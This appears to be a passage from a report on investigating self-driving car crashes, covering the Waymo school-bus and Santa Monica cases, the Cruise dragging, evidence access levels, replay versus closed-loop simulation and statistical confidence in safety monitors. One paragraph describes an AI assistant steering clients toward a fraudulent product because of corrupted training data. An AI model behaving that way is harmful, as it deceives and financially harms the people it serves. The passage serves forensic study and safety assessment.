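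The NTSB's preliminary findings give the order of events on January 12, 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the Waymo car as the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car then sent its question, and another vehicle passed the bus before the worker replied. After the worker answered, the Waymo car drove on, and a vehicle behind followed it. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus in all, none of which crashed.

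According to the published record, the car did the right thing at first, and the first thing to go wrong was the worker's answer. That explains the headline about human error. But a preliminary report summarises initial facts and doesn't determine the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The published sequence doesn't show why the worker answered "No". The worker may have misunderstood the double question, received a poor or outdated image, or taken the passing vehicle as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. To choose between these explanations, investigators need the images the worker received and when each one arrived.

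They also need the car's perception data from the moment it moved off. If the software detected the extended stop arms but followed the worker's answer anyway, Waymo needs to change how the car treats advice. If the software did not detect them, the car could not have caught the worker's mistake, and Waymo needs to fix the perception system.

One wrong answer from remote staff can't explain the other incidents without evidence that remote staff were involved in those too. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations, and they continued after Waymo's software recall in December 2025, according to School Bus Fleet. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one more on March 25, 2026.

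The recall may have stopped cars from misjudging a bus by themselves but not from following bad advice, or it may have fixed neither. Koopman is right that it didn't fully solve the problem, but investigators can't tell from a count of violations which part failed. They would first have to sort the incidents by software version and by whether the car had asked for help.

The count also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. Education Week (2026) reports that police in Austin and Atlanta issued citations to the company, but that some of the security videos also show human drivers passing buses. A fair comparison should account for how often each kind of driver encounters a stopped bus.

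### How access changes the conclusion

Investigators of the same failure can reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) builds a general model of AI investigations around these differences. With white-box access, investigators have the trained model, its training data and the process that produced it. With grey-box access, they have the running system's logs and settings, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, they have only the system's inputs, outputs and outward behaviour.

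In one example, an AI assistant steers a financial firm's clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's developer can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has only its logs, can show with medium confidence that a suspicious document the assistant retrieved doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can show that they are harmful, but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused them.

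The Cruise crash divides up in much the same way.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Street video and photographs | The car stopped, moved off again and dragged the woman | Whether the software had detected her, and whether a remote worker had moved the car |
| The car's logs | The software registered a side impact, chose to pull over and stopped because of a wheel-speed mismatch | Why it registered a side impact, and why it didn't accept the lane it was in |
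| The software's rules and the map | The impact location came from a bad object track, side impacts led to a milder response, and the map was wrong | Why Cruise had not found these weaknesses earlier |

In October 2023, the DMV was in a position close to the top row. Its officials had a video and asked Cruise why the car had moved forward, whether remote staff were connected and whether the car had decided to move by itself. Cruise gave answers that the officials couldn't have worked out from the video. It said that the car had made the decision itself, and that staff were connected but gave no input until after the final stop.

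Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often mixed in practice. In Tempe, the NTSB had the logs and Uber's explanation of its design rules, which were enough to show why a change of label ruined the forecast. Explaining why the classifier kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" would also have required the trained model and probably its training data.

The public often learns only what a car did, even after a company has traced the fault. In 2026 NHTSA investigated 16 crashes of test cars from Avride, another self-driving company, and Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. According to the recall notice, as summarised by The Machine Record, the cars could change lanes or merge without yielding. This tells other road users what to watch for but not whether perception, prediction or planning was at fault.

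### What to collect first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. In a car, a neural network's intermediate values last a fraction of a second, and object lists last until the recorder overwrites them. Trained models and their training data can last for years. Investigators should start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, but they can collect the most short-lived data after a crash only if the car was already recording it. The developer usually keeps the longest-lasting evidence, which is often the best for explaining a cause.

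The running software may also change, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. In the Cruise crash, that link would have had to cover the map as well as the software.

Nobody has yet tested their model on a large set of real investigations, and its examples come from AI assistants, not vehicles. It also grades confidence mainly by investigators' access, although their independence matters too. Exponent inspected the Cruise car, viewed its data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's engineers. But Cruise was paying for the work, and Exponent said it couldn't guarantee that the company's information was accurate or complete. The NTSB depended on Uber for most of its data, but could check the car's motion against Volvo's separate record. An investigation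 report should therefore state what evidence supports each finding and whether anyone outside the company has checked that evidence.

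## Testing a suspected cause by replay and simulation

A timeline shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. In the Austin school bus case, another vehicle passed the bus before the remote worker gave the wrong answer, but the timeline can't show whether that influenced the answer.

To show that X caused a crash, an investigator has to support the counterfactual claim that the crash would not have happened if X had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so engineers rerun the car's software with X changed. Removing a pedestrian from a recording to check a generated explanation works the same way, but that test can end once the software has made its plan. A test of what caused a crash has to continue until the simulated car has either hit something or avoided a collision.

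### Rerunning a crash in six steps

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after its software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Engineers who suspected that error could test it as follows:

1. Restore the exact software, learned models, map and settings that the car was using, together with the recorded sensor data.
2. Rerun the event without any changes. The software should again register a side impact and start to pull over. If it doesn't, the engineers aren't yet testing the system that crashed.
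3. Change one factor. Here they would correct the impact location and leave everything else alone.
4. Rerun the event and see whether the car stays where it is.
5. Repeat this with different values for anything they had to assume, such as the grip of the tyres.
6. Report the whole range of results, including those that don't fit the theory.

Causes can also combine. If the dragging required both the wrong impact location and the wrong map label, correcting either one would have kept the car still. Engineers who tested only the map label would correctly identify it as a cause, but they would be wrong to rule out the collision software. They should test each suspected fault separately, then together, before deciding what to repair.

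### When the recording stops being right

The simplest way to rerun an event is log replay, which runs the software on recorded data. The recorded scene stays fixed, which becomes a problem as soon as the car does something it didn't do in the recording.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a van 25 metres behind it at the same speed. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, who jumps clear. Engineers repair the suspected fault and replay the recording, and this time the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After t seconds, it is

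½ × 4 × t² = 2t² metres

behind its recorded position. The recorded van doesn't slow down, because the real one had no reason to. It reaches the car when 2t² = 25, after 3.5 seconds, and hits it at a closing speed of 14 metres per second. The repair seems to cause a serious crash, but only because the van's driver can't respond to brake lights that never came on during the real drive.

In a closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to what the car does, and the simulator generates new sensor data from the car's new position. The result therefore depends on how the engineers expect those road users to respond.

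| Van driver's response | Result |
|---|---|
| None (log replay) | Hits the car at 14 m/s |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² after 1 second | Stops 5 m behind the car |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | Hits the car at 6 m/s |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds | Stops about 12 m behind the car |

If the van brakes only as hard as the car, its driver has to respond within 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 seconds. The engineers should report that limit as well as the row they consider most likely.

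Log replay is still useful for the first moments of braking. After half a second, the car is only half a metre from its recorded position, so the recorded images are almost right. After 3.5 seconds, they show the road from a point 25 metres too far ahead. Engineers can therefore use replay to find out whether new software detects the pedestrian earlier, but not what happens after it brakes.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many false crashes replay creates. The system turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes in which a learned planner drives a test car. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements, 39–47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because those cars ran into the back of the test car. When the other cars could react, these rear-end collisions fell from 195 to 9 in 656 runs. Li and colleagues also conclude that replay undercounts collisions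 that the test car causes, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Assumptions about people and sensors

In AETHER, each of the other vehicles keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a standard formula. Pedestrians are harder to model. The probability that someone at the kerb steps into the road within a short time Δt is

1 − exp(−λΔt)

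where λ depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the person has waited, and a few other factors. If λ is 0.5 per second, the person has a 39% chance of stepping out within a second.

Li and colleagues estimated most of these effects from recordings of real pedestrians. The recordings contained few cases of vehicles giving way, so they had to choose the size of that effect themselves. The chosen size matters a great deal when engineers ask whether earlier braking would have prevented a crash, because seeing a car slow down may encourage someone to cross.

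The choice of traffic model can also change the score that identical driving receives. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), the same recorded human driving scored 75.86 among cars that followed a simple formula and 94.25 among cars controlled by a learned model. The error can go the other way for automated planners. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises work by Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), who found that formula-based traffic made planners look better than learned traffic did and changed their ranking. Engineers can't correct for this by adding or subtracting a constant, so they have to run the test with more than one traffic model.

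Simulated sensors add errors of their own. UniAD, a learned planner, had a detection score of 0.380 on real camera images. On AETHER's simulated images, it scored 0.265 from the recorded path and 0.242 from three metres to the side, so most of the loss came from the simulation itself. AETHER flags when the car has strayed too far from the recorded path for the simulated images to be reliable. But it sets that limit by comparison with simulated images from the recorded path, so the flag doesn't account for the larger loss already present in those images. Before blaming a planner for missing a simulated pedestrian, engineers should rerun the original drive on simulated images and check that the software still detects what it detected on the road.

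### Missing inputs and random variation

A recording may omit something that influenced the car, such as a remote worker's answer or an object that the software was already tracking when the recording began. Engineers then have to try several plausible values for the missing input. If the crash happens with all of them, that input probably doesn't matter.

Computing delays are easy to overlook. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so it has to add delays artificially. It gives each software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. This suits a general safety test, but investigators of a particular crash need the delays that actually occurred. At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), a car travels 0.76 metres further before braking for each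 extra tenth of a second of delay.

Software modules may also receive messages in a different order on each run. Waymo ran its full test set about ten times with the same software. The collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5%, and the serious-injury score rarely changed by more than 0.6%. Both scores are averages over many scenarios, and a single close call could still end in a collision on some runs but not on others. Ten reruns without a collision are compatible with a collision probability as high as 26%, because at that probability all ten would still be collision-free about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred collision-free reruns would lower that upper limit to 3%.

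Waymo also checks its simulator against about 70 scenarios staged on a test track with soft mannequins. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. This is a cautious way to approve new software, but a simulator in which cars stop slightly too late would pass, and it could wrongly suggest that a repair would not have prevented a crash.

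### When braking hides whether it was needed

Counterfactuals are also needed when no crash happened, to judge whether a safety monitor was right to brake. If the monitor allows a plan and nothing else interferes, the rest of the drive shows whether that was the right decision, but if it brakes, someone has to reconstruct the drive that would have followed. The count of false alarms therefore depends on a simulation, and Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that this simulation is correct.

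Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to calculate how much confidence an assessor can have in a monitor after it makes a mistake. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence compatible with them. In one example, the assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that its error rate is below a chosen limit.

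Let p be the probability of a false alarm and q the probability of a missed danger. If the monitor makes n decisions and the only error is a false alarm, the assessor weighs each possible pair of p and q by

p × (1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻¹

An assessor who knows only that there was one error has to use

(p + q) × (1 − p − q)ⁿ⁻¹

When there are no errors, the assessor gets the same answer with or without information about error types. But suppose the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. To become 95% confident again, an assessor who doesn't know the type of error needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions, while one who does needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many. At ten decisions a second each, 3,000 cars driving around the clock would take four days to make 10¹⁰ decisions and more than ten years to make 10¹³.

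The difference arises because a good monitor might make almost all of its rare errors by missing dangers. A single false alarm is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The figure of 10¹³ assumes that neither type of error can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. Without this minimum, p could be zero for a good monitor. The first formula would then give zero, and no amount of correct driving would restore the assessor's confidence.

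These are worst-case results with illustrative targets, and Salako and Muhammad don't link them to crash rates. The main calculation also treats decisions as independent, although consecutive decisions in the same traffic aren't. Their practical advice is still sound. An assessor with two errors of unknown type should calculate the result for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, then use the lowest result.

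### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The front right of the Waymo car hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

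Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, repeated the comparison to senators, saying the system "would have reacted faster".

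| Claim | Basis | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The car was doing 17 mph | Waymo's account and the NTSB's preliminary facts | Investigators, who have video from the car and the school |
| It hit her at under 6 mph | Waymo's account | Investigators with access to the car's data |
| A human would have hit her at 14 mph | Waymo's model | Only someone with the model's inputs |

The crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) also gives a speed of 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Waymo's public account includes no video, no model inputs and no uncertainty range for the 14 mph figure.

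The model represents a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Its response time comes from data on real drivers and depends on how suddenly the hazard develops, according to Kusano and colleagues. Waymo can adjust the response time, as if choosing a quicker or slower group of people, and uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. Once the modelled driver responds, braking increases steadily up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

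Regulators use similar models. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that UN Regulation 157 uses a simulated skilled and attentive driver to decide which collisions are preventable.

In some ways, Waymo's model overestimates human drivers. It simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one. It also assumes that the driver is always watching the road, but real drivers sometimes look away. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but reviewers of a general model don't check how a company applies it to a particular collision. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that some applications require expert judgement.

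The modelled human's impact speed depends heavily on the assumed response time. As a rough calculation, if both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, and the modelled human needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The human therefore starts braking two metres later, which takes about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If the human responded a tenth of a second sooner or later, the impact speed would be about 12 or 16 mph instead of 14. The Waymo car's impact speed is lower in each case, so the claim that it reacted faster is plausible.

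The assumption that a careful human would also have been driving at 17 mph is more questionable. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers only the driver's reaction once the child is visible, not whether the driver should already have slowed down. He considers a child appearing between vehicles a normal event outside a school during morning dropoff.

The reported speeds allow a rough test of his argument. Braking equally hard over the same distance always reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. The reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human.

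| Driver | Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car, as reported | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Modelled human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo car, approaching more slowly | 15 mph | Stops first, because 15² is less than 253 |
| Modelled human, approaching more slowly | 11 mph | √(121 − 93) = 5.3 mph |

The Waymo car could have stopped in time if it had been traveling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. A human with the model's slower reactions would have hit the girl about as gently as the Waymo car did if they had approached at 11 mph. These figures assume she appears at the same distance from the car in every case. But a slower car would have been further back when she stepped out, and she might have crossed safely or waited.

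Waymo's own research supports Koopman's point. Waymo (2022) reported that, in an earlier simulation study, its software prevented more than half of potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Kusano and colleagues likewise limit their human comparison to the response after another road user does something surprising. The comparison was not meant to show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

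NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious given the time of day and the children nearby. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, calls on Waymo to release the video and show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't mention the 14 mph estimate or determine a cause.

NHTSA's opening document refers to a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB's later account describes vehicles queuing at a stop sign. A simulation of the collision has to place these vehicles correctly, because their positions determine when the girl becomes visible. Waymo could settle much of the dispute by publishing the video and simulation results for a range of approach speeds and human response times.

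### Testing a repair on the road

A company can also test a suspected cause by fixing it and counting the incidents that follow. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the company's software update had stopped its cars from passing school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update.

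The update may have had some effect despite these incidents, because Waymo's cars may have met more school buses afterwards and schools may have looked harder for violations. Engineers could learn more by replaying recordings of the later incidents on the old software, up to the point where the two versions behave differently. If both versions decide to pass the bus for the same reason, the update didn't fix that cause.

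### Software that reconstructs crashes

Much of the work before a simulation is matching records to events, and language models can now do some of it. In *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a system of AI agents on 277 American crashes from 2017 to 2022 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another that was slowing down. One agent reads the crash report and the scene diagram and writes an account of the crash. A second combines that account with data from the vehicles' event data recorders (EDRs) to identify which vehicle hit which and which EDR record belongs to the first collision.

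The system gave the right answer in all 4,155 trials, and three language models produced identical results. Research analysts without specialist training got 36 of the 39 hardest cases right (92.31%). In these cases, the vehicles had several EDR records that were incomplete or in conflict. In a separate comparison, removing the structured reasoning instructions reduced the system's accuracy from 99.7% to 96.5%, so accuracy depends on the system's design as well as the model.

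The result is less certain than the number of trials makes it look. There were 15 trials for each of the 277 crashes, and repeating a crash adds little evidence about new ones. The system made no errors in 39 hard cases, but its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 7%. Two researchers agreed on the answer counted as correct in each case, with a language model flagging possible conflicts, so the system could share their mistakes.

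Another risk is that a language model will repeat a wrong detail from a police report. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers inserted one false detail into realistic medical cases, and language models repeated or elaborated on it in 50–82% of their answers. An investigator should therefore be able to trace every statement in a generated account to a particular record.

Xu and colleagues' system also doesn't test causes. It can establish that an EDR record belongs to the striking car and that the driver braked 0.8 seconds before impact, but not whether braking a second earlier would have prevented the crash. All the crashes studied were of one type, and an EDR doesn't record an automated driving system's forecasts or planned paths. After a robotaxi crash, such a system could save investigators time by assembling the timeline. They would still need the car's software and a simulator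 checked against the original event to find out what would have changed the outcome.
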